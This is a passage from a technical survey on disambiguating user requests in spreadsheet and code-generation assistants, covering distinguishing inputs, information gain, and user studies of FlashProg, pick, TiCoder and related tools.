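Spreadsheet assistants mostly return one answer to a typed request. Google's help page for Gemini in Google Sheets describes a formula that the user can insert and a "Retry" button that generates another version, which may well be based on the same interpretation of the request. Google (2025) also announced that Gemini can return multiple formulas for complex tasks or "when there are several ways to achieve a result". The quoted phrase describes different methods of reaching one result, so all the formulas could compute the same trailing average.

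Copilot in Excel edits the workbook directly by default. According to Microsoft's *Get started with Copilot in Excel*, it then reviews its work and checks whether the result matches the user's intent. This review may catch coding errors, but if the request doesn't specify which seven days to average, Copilot has no record of the user's choice to check the result against. In a separate plan mode, the user can review and confirm a single plan before Copilot changes anything. For individual formulas, Microsoft's *Get data insights with Copilot in Excel* describes Copilot suggesting one formula with an explanation. According to a Microsoft training page, Copilot can also suggest several formula columns for users who aren't sure how to write a formula.

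Google's data preparation tool for BigQuery, its cloud database service, is closer to Data Formulator's original design. When a user clicks on a column, the tool suggests several transformations on separate cards, according to Google's *Prepare data with Gemini*. The user can preview each result. They can also edit one to three cells to show what the column should look like, and Gemini then generates new suggestions. According to the *BigQuery data preparation overview*, each card has a description and the SQL code, and the preview uses a sample of the data, which may not include unusual rows. When the user types a description instead of choosing a card, Gemini writes a single SQL expression.

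The same tool handles duplicates with a menu. The user can keep the first row in each group, the last row or any row, or remove only rows that match in every column. The user can also choose how to sort the rows. For the conference table with repeated attendees, "last" keeps the latest registration if the user sorts by date, and the most expensive one if the user sorts by fee. The menu always shows these options, even if the model doesn't detect that the request was ambiguous, but designers can build such menus only for choices they anticipate.

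Some assistants for company databases respond to ambiguous questions with text instead of query results. Xu and colleagues found in the vendors' documentation that Snowflake's Cortex Analyst declines a question it classifies as ambiguous and suggests other wordings. Databricks' Genie asks a clarifying question if the people who set it up instructed it to, and Microsoft's Fabric data agent also depends on such instructions. When these assistants do answer, they use one interpretation of the question and state it.

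Users of any of these products can still ask for a comparison instead of pressing "Retry". They can ask the assistant to list the things their request could mean and calculate a column for each. For the moving average, a good response would put the centred and trailing columns side by side.

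## How can a tool find the rows on which candidates disagree?

Putting two columns of averages side by side still leaves the user to search 366 rows for one worth checking. A tool can do the searching, because it can run the programs. The general procedure is:

1. Run every candidate program on the available inputs.
2. For each input, group the candidates by their output.
3. Pick the input that divides the candidates best and ask the user for the right output.
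4. Discard the candidates that gave a different output.
5. Repeat until the remaining candidates agree on every input.

An input that divides the candidates is a distinguishing row, so whatever the user answers, at least one candidate has to go.

### Which row tells the tool most?

Suppose the candidates are a centred average, a trailing average that requires all seven days, and a trailing average that uses whatever days are available. The first two leave a cell empty when the window is incomplete. Every day of 2020 distinguishes at least two of the candidates, except the occasional day when two averages happen to be equal, but some days are more useful than others.

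To measure this, let P(p) be the probability that p is the program the user wants. The tool's uncertainty is the entropy of these probabilities, H = −Σ P(p) log₂ P(p), measured in bits. One bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely options, and three equally likely programs give log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. The expected information gain of a row is the uncertainty before the user answers minus the average uncertainty afterwards:

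IG(x) = H(before) − Σₐ P(a) · H(after answer a),

where P(a) is the total probability of the candidates that output a for row x.

On 4 January, the trailing average that needs all seven days gives an empty cell, the other trailing average gives 47.75, and the centred one gives 47.2857. Any answer the user picks leaves only one program, so the row provides the full 1.58 bits. On a day in June, the two trailing programs give the same number. There is a 2/3 chance that the user picks that number, which leaves two programs and one bit of uncertainty. The expected gain is therefore 1.58 − 2/3, or 0.92 bits.

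| Days in 2020 | Trailing, all seven days required | Trailing, days available | Centred | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 January | empty | a number | empty | 0.92 bits |
| 4 to 6 January | empty | a number | a different number | 1.58 bits |
| 7 January to 28 December | a number | the same number | a different number | 0.92 bits |
| 29 to 31 December | a number | the same number | empty | 0.92 bits |

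Only three of the 366 rows can distinguish all the candidates with one answer. If the tool asks about a day in June and the user picks the trailing value, it must then ask about one of the first six days of January, the only rows on which the two trailing programs disagree.

*Information-theoretic User Interaction* (Tiwari, Radhakrishna and colleagues, 2020) uses a shortcut for this calculation. When the user always answers correctly, a row's expected gain equals the entropy of the answer, so the tool only has to group the candidates by their output on that row and add up each group's probability. The best row to ask about is the one with the highest entropy, which means the tool is least able to predict the user's answer.

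### From any distinguishing row to the best one

Susmit Jha, Sumit Gulwani, Sanjit Seshia and Ashish Tiwari proposed distinguishing inputs in 2010. As Jha and Seshia (2015) explain in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, the system starts with a program that fits the examples. It then uses a constraint solver, which searches for values that satisfy a set of logical conditions, to look for a second program that also fits the examples but gives a different output for some input. If the solver finds one, it returns the program and the input, and the system requests the right output for that input. If none exists, every candidate program that fits the examples gives the same outputs. The method is useful when no one can easily check a program against a full specification, for instance when analysts work out what deliberately obscured malware does.

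The solver looks for any input that separates two programs, but that input may do little to separate the rest. Two groups independently developed ways to choose better inputs. Tiwari and colleagues pick the row with the highest expected gain. Ji, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Question Selection for Interactive Program Synthesis*, consider the worst answer the user could give for each row and pick the row where that answer leaves the remaining programs with the least total probability. For the moving averages, both methods choose from the rows for 4, 5 and 6 January, where the worst answer leaves a third of the probability instead of two thirds. Both methods optimize only the next question because finding the best sequence of questions is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

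An example from Ji and colleagues shows why the choice of input matters. The user wants a program that returns the smaller of two numbers, and one of the nine candidates always returns 0. If the tool asks only about pairs such as (0, 1) and (0, 5), where the right output is 0, it can never distinguish that candidate from the correct program. The pair (−1, 1) eliminates at least five of the nine candidates whatever the user answers.

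Ji and colleagues compared three ways of choosing questions. They tested them on 150 text-editing problems of the kind that come up in spreadsheets and 16 program-repair problems, using a computer to simulate a user who always answered correctly.

| How the tool chose its questions | Average questions, text editing | Average questions, program repair |
|---|---|---|
| Any distinguishing input, at random | 4.1 | 13.0 |
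| The input with the best worst case | 3.5 | 7.4 |
| A method that also stops when it is nearly sure | 2.9 | 6.5 |

On the text problems, choosing the best row instead of a random distinguishing row saved little more than half a question. A simple tool that shows the user any row on which candidates disagree therefore gets most of the benefit. The difference is larger when a problem needs many questions.

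The tool also needed to compare only a small sample of the possible programs. The text problems typically allowed about 10²⁵ programs, but using a sample of 20 to choose questions worked almost as well as using 5,000. However, Ji and colleagues' tool could draw a new sample after every answer. A tool that starts with 20 programs from a language model has to generate more once the user has ruled most of them out.

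The method that stops early returned a wrong program in 0.6% of cases. One of its rules is to stop asking questions when a single program has more than, say, 95% of the probability. Ji and colleagues based their probabilities on the size of each program. If a tool instead based them on how often a language model writes each program, and the model wrote a trailing window 96 times out of 100, the tool would ask no questions under this rule, even if the user wanted a centred window. Tiwari and colleagues treat this as a trade-off between asking needless questions about a correct program and failing to ask about a wrong one.

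A tool may not have time to run many programs on every row of a large table. Tiwari and colleagues group rows with similar inputs and outputs and test a few from each group. They also mention that Microsoft's Azure ML Workbench used the idea commercially, suggesting the rows from the user's data that would best settle what the transformation should do.

Language models can also choose the inputs. In the *CodeARC* benchmark (2025), a model gets a few examples of what a hidden function does, tries new inputs on it, and writes a program to match it. The hidden function supplies the right output for each new input, so no user has to work it out.

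### Questions from the user's own data

FlashProg, a prototype by Mayer and colleagues, extracts tables from text files, web pages and spreadsheets. The user highlights a few pieces of text, and the tool learns a program that highlights the rest. When the program fits the user's highlights but makes mistakes elsewhere, the user can correct it in two ways besides giving more examples.

One approach is to let the user browse alternatives for parts of the program. FlashProg displays the program in English, and clicking on a part opens a list of up to five replacements, each with the number of highlights it would add or remove. In an example from Mayer and colleagues, an invented user, Alice, wants to extract the author list from each entry in a bibliography. The program starts each list in the right place but ends it too early. She tries the first alternative for the end position and accepts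 it after the preview shows that it works. The corrected rule takes everything from the first space to the first full stop after a capitalised word, which Mayer and colleagues admit is hard even for a programmer to think of.

Users can also answer questions about where candidate programs disagree. FlashProg makes ten alternative programs by swapping parts of its top-ranked program, runs them on the user's document, and finds the first place where an alternative's output differs from the top-ranked program's. It then asks the user which of the two pieces of text to highlight, if either. For a user extracting individual authors, one question is whether to highlight "D. Richards" or "C. D. Richards". FlashProg adds the answer to its examples and learns the program again.

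FlashProg doesn't calculate information gain, so its questions may not be the most efficient. But they are always about text in the user's own file, so Alice can look at the bibliography to check the author's name. The 2010 method, by contrast, could invent inputs. In the user study, no one needed more than five rounds of questions for a single field.

In that study, 29 people extracted data from a list of bank addresses, a page of Amazon search results for "chair", and a log of five bioinformatics experiments. Their programming experience ranged from none to nearly 20 years. Each person used a basic version of FlashProg for one file, a version with browsing for another, and a version with questions for the third. Three groups used the versions in different orders. Everyone received a sample of the correct result, so they knew what to extract.

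Mayer and colleagues measured errors at 31 values they had chosen in advance because they were easy to get wrong. Counting every wrong value would have let one mistake dominate the error count. For example, someone who missed a whole experiment in the log would have had more than 140 wrong values but been counted as making two errors.

| | Answering questions | Browsing alternatives |
|---|---|---|
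| Errors compared with the basic version | fewer (p = 0.01) | fewer (p = 0.06) |
| Participants who used the feature | 27 of 29 | 13 of 29 |
| Average usefulness rating, from 1 to 7 | 5.4 | 4.2 |
| Participants who rated it above the other | 15 | 4 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the feature had no effect. Mayer and colleagues call both reductions significant, but the p-value for browsing is above the usual limit of 0.05. Neither feature made people measurably slower.

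The evidence for questions is also stronger because the list of alternatives probably didn't prevent many errors. Most participants never opened the program description, and nine of the 13 who did never reported using the list. Mayer and colleagues suggest that people with the browsing version may have noticed more mistakes just because they spent longer looking at the screen.

More than 50 other people quit the study before finishing, so those who finished may have been unusually patient. FlashProg's questions did not make participants more willing to trust the program on other files, which seems reasonable because it asked only about differences in the file they were working on.

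### Correcting the program instead of its output

A person who can read code may prefer to point to the faulty step. In *Programming Not Only by Example*, Peleg, Shoham and Yahav (2017) built a tool that shows one candidate program at a time, with the intermediate result after each step. The programmer can mark steps that the next candidate must keep or leave out.

In one test, 32 developers worked on three small tasks, such as finding the most frequent word in a text. One group could respond to a wrong program only with a new example, another only by marking its steps, and a third could do both. The first group had to work out why the program was wrong and then invent an input that would expose the error, doing by hand what a tool does when it searches for a distinguishing row. A typical round took this group 71 to 168 seconds, depending on the task, compared with 50 to 61 seconds for the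 group that could only mark steps.

However, marking steps took more rounds, and total time did not differ significantly. The developers who could only mark steps also ended up with a correct program less often than those who gave examples. Among those who finished each task, the rates of correct programs were 78% versus 100%, 57% versus 73%, and 87% versus 90%. The groups had only about ten people each, so the smaller differences are weak evidence.

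Peleg and colleagues also ran sessions in which an expert who knew the target program chose every response. One task was to compute the mean of the next three values from each position in a list, a kind of moving average. The first example fitted 125 programs no longer than the correct one. One well-chosen second example was enough to reach the correct program, whereas rejecting candidates one by one could have meant going through all 125.

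No example can distinguish two programs that give the same output on every input, such as one that reverses a list twice and one that leaves the list alone. Developers in the examples group kept seeing useless steps like the double reversal and had no way to remove them. One complained that the tool "insists on using take(5) no matter what I do". A user who only wants the right table can ignore such steps, but they make the code harder to check by reading.

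### Choosing a database query by its results

In *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples*, Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) tested whether people who don't program can pick the right SQL query by answering such questions. One request was to find the first names of students who have both a cat and a dog. A wrong query lists the first names of cat owners and of dog owners, then keeps the names on both lists. Even an expert can miss the mistake when reading the code. But in a tiny database where Alice Jones owns only a dog and Alice Smith owns only a cat, the wrong query returns "Alice" and the right one returns nothing.

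To find such databases automatically, the tool first has Codex, the model that Data Formulator used, write up to 4,000 candidate queries for each request. The tool drops queries that fail, merges those that give the same results on 1,000 random databases, and keeps the 16 most frequent groups. How often Codex wrote the queries in a group determines that group's starting probability.

Next, the tool generates many large random databases and keeps the one with the highest expected information gain. It then repeatedly deletes 5% of the records at random, trying again if a deletion makes the database less informative, until at most 30 records remain. The user sees the request, the small database and up to six possible results, plus "none of the above".

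People make mistakes, so the tool does not discard a query after one contrary answer. It lowers the query's probability using Bayes' rule:

P(query | answer) ∝ P(query) × P(answer | query).

Zhong and colleagues at first assumed that a user knows the right answer 70% of the time and otherwise picks at random. With three possible answers, as in the moving-average example, such a user picks the right output 80% of the time and each wrong one 10% of the time. If the user picks 47.2857 for 4 January, the centred program's probability rises from 33% to 80%. If the user also picks the centred value for 5 January, it rises to 97%. Because the user may be wrong, the 4 January row yields 0.66 bits of information instead of 1.58.

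The participants were 11 university students who had not studied computer science and had never used SQL. They watched a 12-minute tutorial and then judged results for 240 requests from Spider, a standard collection of database questions. Two or three students saw each request, and each student answered about two questions on it. The databases had eight records on average.

| Difficulty of the request | Codex's most frequent query correct | Query correct after the students' answers | Experts' original query correct | Correct query among the candidates |
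|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 78% | 83% | 93% | 91% |
| Medium | 65% | 80% | 78% | 91% |
| Hard | 43% | 73% | 63% | 92% |
| Extra hard | 36% | 47% | 50% | 69% |
| All | 59% | 75% | 75% | 88% |

Individual students chose the right result only 72% of the time. The final choice was more reliable because it combined several answers with Codex's preferences. A single user checking one request would provide fewer answers to combine.

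There are reasons to be cautious about the tie with the experts. Spider's experts wrote their queries from scratch rather than choosing from 16 candidates, and they favoured short queries so that models could learn them more easily. Two of the researchers used their own tool to decide which queries were correct, and they corrected 61 of the 240 originals. One of Spider's creators agreed with the corrections, many of which involved unusual cases. For example, the original query for the youngest person returns only one name when two people tie for youngest, and the original count of concerts per singer leaves out singers who have given none.

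Small databases made the questions possible to answer. With a simulated user who never made mistakes, the tool reached 91% accuracy using databases totaling ten records per request. Asking one question about Spider's own sample databases gave 86% accuracy, but those averaged 33,295 records, too many for anyone to work through by hand.

The task could be tiring even with small databases. Some students found it boring, and one question required adding 170,115 and 50,456. Other students wasted time on requests that had no clear answer, such as counting Kyle's friends when the database contained two students named Kyle. The tool relies on the user knowing which result is right, but a user who has not yet thought about the case has to decide, and may just guess.

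The row with the highest expected gain isn't always the easiest to judge. On 4 January, the two numbers differ by less than half a degree, so the user has to do arithmetic to choose between them. An invented table could make the choice obvious. If one day is 70 degrees and all the others are 0, every window that includes the warm day averages 10. The user only has to say whether the average should rise on that day or three days before it. But these temperatures look strange, and Zhong and colleagues found that unnatural databases confused people.

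### When the tool finds no difference

If a tool finds no distinguishing row, the candidates may still differ. No general method can decide whether two arbitrary programs always give the same output. For any program Q, suppose program A outputs 0 for every number n, while program B runs Q for n steps and outputs 1 if Q has finished and 0 otherwise. A and B are equivalent exactly when Q never finishes. A method that could always decide equivalence could therefore decide whether any program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

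Tools avoid the problem by restricting the programming language or by testing a limited set of inputs, which may miss a difference. If two queries differ on one random database in 1,000, a test on 1,000 random databases has a 37% chance of finding no difference. Zhong and colleagues' tool would then merge the two queries and never ask the user to choose between them.

Sometimes the programs differ but no row in the user's data shows it. Suppose one trailing average uses the last seven rows and another uses the last seven calendar days, and both leave the cell empty unless they have seven readings. They give identical columns for 2020 because no day is missing. A tool like FlashProg could not generate a question to distinguish them, and for this table either program would do. But if a later table has no reading for 10 March, the first program's average for 12 March will use readings from as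 far back as 5 March, while the second program will leave the cell empty. To find this difference in advance, the tool would have to invent a table with a missing day.

The right program may also be missing from the candidates. In Zhong and colleagues' study, this happened for 12% of all requests and 31% of the hardest ones, and the students could not have selected the right program whatever they answered. An option such as "none of the above" helps when the user sees that every output is wrong. In FlashProg, the user can reject both suggestions or highlight the right text by hand, and the tool then looks for programs that fit.

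A wrong candidate can also survive because it happens to give the right output. Suppose the user wants the average of the seven days before each date, not counting the date itself, and the candidates are the same three moving averages, none of which does this. On 4 January, the user correctly picks the empty cell, because there are not yet seven earlier days. The tool then keeps only the trailing average that requires all seven days, and calculates that no uncertainty remains. One more question about an ordinary row, such as 8 January, would reveal the mistake, because the remaining program gives 46.43 and the user would expect 47.29.

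## Do users choose better by judging examples than by reading code?

In the study by Zhong and colleagues, students who judged query results did better than Codex alone, but nobody tried to choose a query by reading the code. Prasad, Austen and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*. Users of their tool, which is called pick, accept or reject small cases, and their answers determine which candidate remains. On four problems about text patterns, people who judged cases without seeing the patterns were right 70% of the time on average, compared with 40% for people who chose from a list of patterns.

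The tool handles regular expressions, access-control policies and linear temporal logic (a notation for statements about how things change over time), but it doesn't write code for tables. Everything it handles gives a yes-or-no answer. A regular expression matches a piece of text or doesn't, a policy permits a request or doesn't, and a temporal formula is true or false of a sequence of events.

### How judgments become votes

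The user types a description, such as "Unix filepaths", and a language model writes roughly four candidates. Candidates can also come from several models, small changes to an existing candidate, or mistakes that people are known to make. Known mistakes are useful when a model's candidates nearly always reflect the same interpretation of a request. For example, if the model wrote only trailing moving averages, a list of common confusions about moving averages would supply a centred candidate.

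The tool then looks for cases that separate the candidates. Write L(A) for the set of cases that candidate A accepts, and ¬L(A) for all the others. A case separates A from B if it belongs to one of these two sets:

L(A) ∩ ¬L(B) or L(B) ∩ ¬L(A).

The method therefore needs a notation that lets a computer work out these sets, check whether they are empty, and produce a member. If both sets are empty, the two candidates are equivalent and the tool groups them. Regular expressions and temporal logic meet these conditions, but Python in general does not. Access policies meet them once the tool limits the number of people and documents it considers.

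The user sees two cases at a time and accepts or rejects each one, or marks it "unsure", which has no effect on the votes. Accepting a case gives a vote in favour to every candidate that accepts it and a vote against to every candidate that doesn't. Rejecting a case gives a vote against to every candidate that accepts it, but no votes in favour. Otherwise a candidate could win merely because the user disliked what the others accepted. The tool drops a candidate after two votes against. Prasad and colleagues illustrate the rule with four candidates for file paths:

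| Case | User's answer | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Candidate 3 | Candidate 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| /a/a | accept | for | against | against | for |
| ../a/ | accept | against | for | against, dropped | for |
| /a | accept | for | against, dropped | already dropped | for |
| // | reject | against, dropped | already dropped | already dropped | no vote |

Candidate 4 is the only one left, and it has three votes in its favour.

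In early trials, a single vote against a candidate eliminated it, and many participants eliminated every candidate. When the researchers required two votes instead, the share of participants who did this fell by 27% on average.

A short calculation shows why the second vote matters so much. Every mistaken judgment counts against the right candidate, because the user has either rejected a case it accepts or accepted a case it rejects. If each judgment is wrong with probability e, independently of the others, the right candidate survives k judgments with probability

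- (1 − e)^k if one vote against is enough to drop it
- (1 − e)^k + k·e·(1 − e)^(k−1) if it takes two.

If a user judges correctly 90% of the time, the right candidate has a 59% chance of surviving five judgments under the first rule and a 92% chance under the second. But the second rule requires the user to judge more cases to eliminate the wrong candidates, and sometimes there aren't enough. For example, two patterns may differ only in whether they match an empty string. The tool then lowers the limit to one.

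### Choosing a text pattern

For the first experiment, Prasad and colleagues recruited people with programming experience through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. For each problem, one group of 50 could choose one of four listed patterns, answer that none was right, or say they were unsure. A second group of 50 judged cases and could see the list, and a third group of 50 judged cases without seeing it.

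| Problem | Chose from the list | Judged cases, list visible | Judged cases, list hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words made of a's and b's | 22% | 60% | 72% |
| Times on a 24-hour clock | 62% | 66% | 84% |
| Calendar dates | 26% | 70% | 66% |
| Variable names | 50% | 58% | 58% |

Both groups that judged cases did significantly better on the a-and-b words and the dates (p < 0.001), but neither did on the variable names. On the times, the group without the list did better than the group that only had the list (p = 0.024). This difference is marked as significant in the paper's table but described as not significant in its text, and it would not be significant after correcting for the table's 12 comparisons.

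The first problem asked for words of at least two letters with a "b" in every even position. Of the 50 people who chose from the list, 19 picked a plausible-looking pattern that matches only words with an even number of letters, so it wrongly rejects "aba". Deciding whether "aba" fits the description only requires checking its second letter. Experience with regular expressions did little to prevent mistakes. Of the 13 people in this group who used them regularly, none got both this problem and the dates problem right.

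Judging cases may have helped less with variable names because the decisive cases look odd. The description allows a name to start with an underscore and doesn't require anything after it. One wrong candidate differs from the right one only in rejecting names made entirely of underscores, such as "_". Even if the tool finds this case, a participant who thinks a lone underscore can't be a name will vote against the right pattern.

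### When no candidate is right

None of the four patterns for calendar dates was correct, though participants didn't know this. Of the 50 people who chose from the list, 32 picked a wrong pattern and five were unsure. The most popular pattern, picked by 19 people, had the month lengths mixed up, so it accepted 31 April and rejected 31 January. Such dates are easy to judge, but the pattern itself is a long string of numbers and brackets. In the two groups that judged examples, 70% and 66% of people correctly ended up with no pattern.

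Part of this success may be luck, because people can also eliminate every candidate by making mistakes. In the access-policy experiment, where a correct candidate always existed, the groups that judged cases eliminated every candidate two to four times as often as the group that chose from a list. Some participants may have reached the right result for the dates through similar mistakes, without noticing what was wrong with each pattern.

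An empty result is still safer than a wrong program, because the user can see that something has gone wrong. Prasad and colleagues counted both as failures whenever a correct candidate existed, so their accuracy figures don't reflect this advantage. After an empty result, the user can revise the description without starting again, because the tool applies the earlier judgments to the new candidates and also sends those judgments to the model.

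Seeing the list of patterns made no significant difference to people who judged cases, on any of the four problems. This suggests that users who can't read code may not lose much by judging cases alone. But groups of 50 can be too small to reveal a real difference, and on the times problem the group that didn't see the list did better by 18 points. In each group, 44 of 50 participants thought a list was or would be useful.

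### Access policies and temporal logic

The second experiment used policies about who may read or change something. One governs a gradebook used by faculty, students and teaching assistants. A case is a single request, such as a teaching assistant asking to grade a submitted assignment. Policies are hard to check by reading because roles overlap, as when a teaching assistant is also a student.

A language model wrote each correct policy, and the researchers altered it to make three wrong ones. One permitted extra requests, one permitted too few, and one made both kinds of error. Each group again had 50 people.

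| Policy | Chose from the list | Judged cases, list visible | Judged cases, list hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting documents | 40% | 66% | 70% |
| Gradebook | 46% | 68% | 66% |
| Servers and firewalls | 46% | 60% | 64% |

People who judged cases were more accurate than the control group on all three policies, but the evidence is weaker than for text patterns. For the accounting policy, both groups that judged cases did significantly better than the control group. For the gradebook, only the group with the list visible did (p = 0.043, against 0.070 for the other group), and for the servers neither did. These policies were deliberately short so that people could read them. Real policies can cover hundreds of roles, which makes them much harder to read but doesn't make each request any longer.

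The third experiment compared 50 people who were not expected to know temporal logic with trained people from two earlier studies, rather than with a group that chose from a list. The problems concerned a panel of coloured lights. The trained people had written formulas for descriptions such as "Red is on in exactly one state", and many had made mistakes. One wrong formula requires red to be on at some point and off from then on, which still allows it to have been on earlier. Prasad and colleagues used the formulas from those studies as candidates, and the untrained participants judged diagrams of lights going on and off.

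The untrained participants answered 56% of questions correctly, compared with 43% and 44% for the trained participants in the earlier studies. They did significantly better on only one of the three problems, the one about red being on once. Across all three problems, the statistical test supports only the conclusion that the untrained participants were at most 10 percentage points worse than the trained ones. The comparison also favours the untrained participants, because they chose from candidates that always included a correct formula, while the trained participants had to write one.

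### Approving tests that the model wrote

Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, tried a similar approach on ordinary Python functions. Their system, TiCoder, uses a language model to write both candidate functions and tests, each of which consists of an input and a proposed output. TiCoder asks the user about the test that comes closest to splitting the candidates evenly between those that pass and those that fail. The user can answer that the test should pass, that it should fail, or that the input makes no sense for the function. TiCoder then drops the candidates that contradict the answer and either asks about another test or displays the remaining candidates.

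In one example, the user wants a function that accepts two lowercase words joined by an underscore. TiCoder prompts the user to decide whether the function should accept "aa_bb_cc". The user says no, which eliminates candidate functions that allow any number of words.

TiCoder scores a test by dividing the number of functions in the smaller group by the number in the larger one, so an even split scores 1. It can ask the user only about inputs that the model generated. If the model's tests for a moving average all use dates from the middle of the year, the user will never get a question about 31 December.

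The splitting score can also be highest for a test with no correct answer. One task asks for the ratio of zeroes to non-zeroes in a list of numbers. The highest-scoring test gave the function an empty list and expected 0. Of 80 candidate functions, 8 passed this test, 11 failed it and 61 crashed, for a score of 8/11. But the reference program also crashes on an empty list, so the simulated user could only answer that the input made no sense, and TiCoder dropped no candidates.

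Fifteen Python programmers took part in the study. Lahiri, one of the system's creators, later described them as professional developers, but the paper's list shows six people from industry and nine from academia. Each participant worked on three tasks, with a different assistant for each. All three assistants started with the same five functions, one correct and four that GPT-3.5 had got wrong. The first assistant only displayed them. The second showed two tests for approval, and the third showed the tests' inputs and asked the participant to supply the outputs. Participants could also run the functions themselves.

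| | No tests | Approve or reject tests | Supply the outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average time | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |
| Self-reported mental load, from 0 to 100 | 45 | 28 | 30 |

The increase from 40% to 84% was significant (p = 0.001), but the increase to 64% was not. Both kinds of test significantly reduced mental load, and neither significantly changed the time taken. Each person used each assistant once, so each average comes from about 15 attempts.

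Participants who judged the tests correctly still had to choose among three or four functions. A random choice would be right 20% of the time with five functions and 25% to 33% of the time with three or four, so the shorter list explains only a small part of the improvement. Fakhoury and colleagues suggest that the tests also gave participants concrete examples to reason about. One task involved an "increasing contiguous subsequence", and participants without tests struggled even to ask what that meant until they made up an example.

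Participants made more mistakes when supplying an output than when approving one. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. Everyone who saw 0 as the proposed output approved it, but half of those who had to supply the output wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have approved a 3 if the model had proposed it. In another task, both proposed outputs were wrong and every participant noticed, so people don't simply approve whatever they see. But those cases were easier, such as deciding whether "Hello_world" consists of lowercase words.

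A single wrong answer in TiCoder removes every correct function, because the tool doesn't check the answer against a second one. The participant can then succeed only by realising that none of the remaining functions is right. Fakhoury and colleagues therefore consider it essential to let users skip a test.

### Gains with a simulated user

To test TiCoder on more problems, Fakhoury and colleagues replaced the person with each problem's reference program, which always gives the right output. They used 591 short Python problems from MBPP and HumanEval and had each model write 100 candidate functions per problem. They call the results an upper bound on what real users could achieve.

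| GPT-4-32k, share of problems solved | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| One function, no questions | 67.1% | 60.7% |
| After one test, approved or rejected | 81.6% | 76.1% |
| After five tests, approved or rejected | 83.7% | 79.5% |
| After five tests, with outputs corrected | 85.8% | 82.5% |

Most of the gain came from the first question. Correcting outputs worked best here because the simulated user never miscalculates, but the result with people was the reverse.

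The paper's abstract reports an average improvement of 45.97 percentage points within five questions, and a later passage gives 45.73, but neither figure matches the paper's detailed results. Averaged over the seven models and two problem sets, the improvement is about 33.5 points with corrected outputs and 26 points when the user only approves or rejects tests. The weakest models raise both averages. For GPT-3.5 and the two versions of GPT-4, five questions with corrected outputs added 16 to 22 points. Current models would have even less room to improve on problems this easy.

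Some of the gain may come from ranking rather than from the answers. TiCoder ranks the remaining functions by how many of the model's tests they pass, while the comparison figure is the accuracy of one function drawn at random. A fairer comparison would rank the functions the same way without asking any questions, but the researchers don't report one.

The TiCoder researchers also compared asking questions with putting tests in the request. Giving GPT-4-32k one correct test in its instructions raised its score on MBPP from 67.1% to 78.3%, and giving it all the tests raised it to 80.9%. Asking one TiCoder question raised it slightly more, to 81.6%. Even when given every test, the model sometimes wrote a function that failed one.

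### Concrete cases and general rules

Besides tests, which each cover one input, a model can write assertions, which are general rules that the output should satisfy for every input. Assertions would save the user from judging many cases, but people judge them poorly. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026), 86 Python programmers decided whether assertions by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 correctly described short functions. They recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, with about equal confidence in both cases. More experienced programmers did no better.

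The worst result involved a function that returns the elements two lists share, without duplicates. Only 10% of participants noticed that one assertion about it was wrong. The assertion fails when the first list is 1, 1, 2 and the second is 1, 4, because it requires the shared 1 to appear twice. Lahiri illustrates TiCoder with almost the same task, but asks whether the specific lists 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 should give 2, 2. A user who wants no duplicates can see at once that they should not. No experiment has tested both forms of the question on the same people, though the contrast fits the results for pick.

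Plain-language explanations didn't help participants judge the assertions. When an explanation left out part of what the assertion required, participants were less accurate than with a complete explanation (p = 0.037) and more confident than with none (p = 0.005). In a smaller think-aloud study of ten programmers, Kaufman and Murali found that people who judged an assertion to be wrong had usually worked through an example that violated it. Often they already suspected a problem and used the example to confirm it. If a tool supplied such examples, users wouldn't have to suspect a problem first.

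Neither pick's user study nor TiCoder's appears to have been independently replicated. A companion publication to the pick study, *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages (Artifact)*, provides anonymised data and software that reproduces the study's screens and calculations, so other researchers could repeat it. *Understanding Specification-Driven Code Generation with LLMs* (2026) sets out a peer-reviewed plan for studying how users define and refine tests while a model writes code. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025), a survey, suggests comparing two approaches, asking users a few targeted questions and asking them to approve every test, which would show how many interruptions users need to put up with.

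### How many cases can a person judge?

Users get tired, and their mistakes accumulate. In the temporal logic experiment, participants who reached the right formula judged a median of 8 cases when there were three candidates, 16 when there were seven and 14 when there were nine. By the formula above, even with the two-vote rule, a user who is right 90% of the time has only a 58% chance of keeping the right candidate through 14 judgments, and one who is right 95% of the time has an 85% chance. Reviewing earlier answers can help, and pick displays them all so that users can change one, but few participants did.

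Kaufman and Murali limited their study to ten assertions per person because participants in a trial run began to lose attention after ten. Single cases take less time to judge than assertions, so people may well be able to judge more of them before losing attention.

Table results can be slow to judge too. The students in Zhong and colleagues' study took one to two hours to complete 30 requests, or roughly one to two minutes per question, even though the databases were small. By contrast, Prasad and colleagues estimate that judging a case in pick takes several seconds. The students' accuracy also varied widely by person and by subject.

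### From text patterns to tables

These results carry over best to transformations that work on one row at a time. Extracting a last name from a full name is much like matching a text pattern, because the user can judge each case from one short input and one short output. Filters are even more similar, since each row is either kept or removed.

Prasad and colleagues left out SQL because its cases are usually neither small nor self-contained. A query has meaning only together with a database, and checking its result may require going back through several tables. For example, nobody can tell whether a total computed from 10,000 rows is right just by looking at it. Prasad and colleagues suggest that a tool for queries would need to shrink the input, or summarise or draw the output.

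A moving average falls between these extremes. A case needs only the few days around a date, but users must do arithmetic to judge the output. Applying the idea behind paired cases can remove most of that work. Research on learning suggests that people notice a feature more easily when two examples differ in it and little else. A case can separate the candidates well and still fail to make the difference clear. For instance, the date 22-04-2012 shows that the day comes first, but 10-10-2012 leaves the order unclear.

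For the moving average, a tool could first tell the user that the temperatures for 1 to 7 January average 47.29, then show that number in two places:

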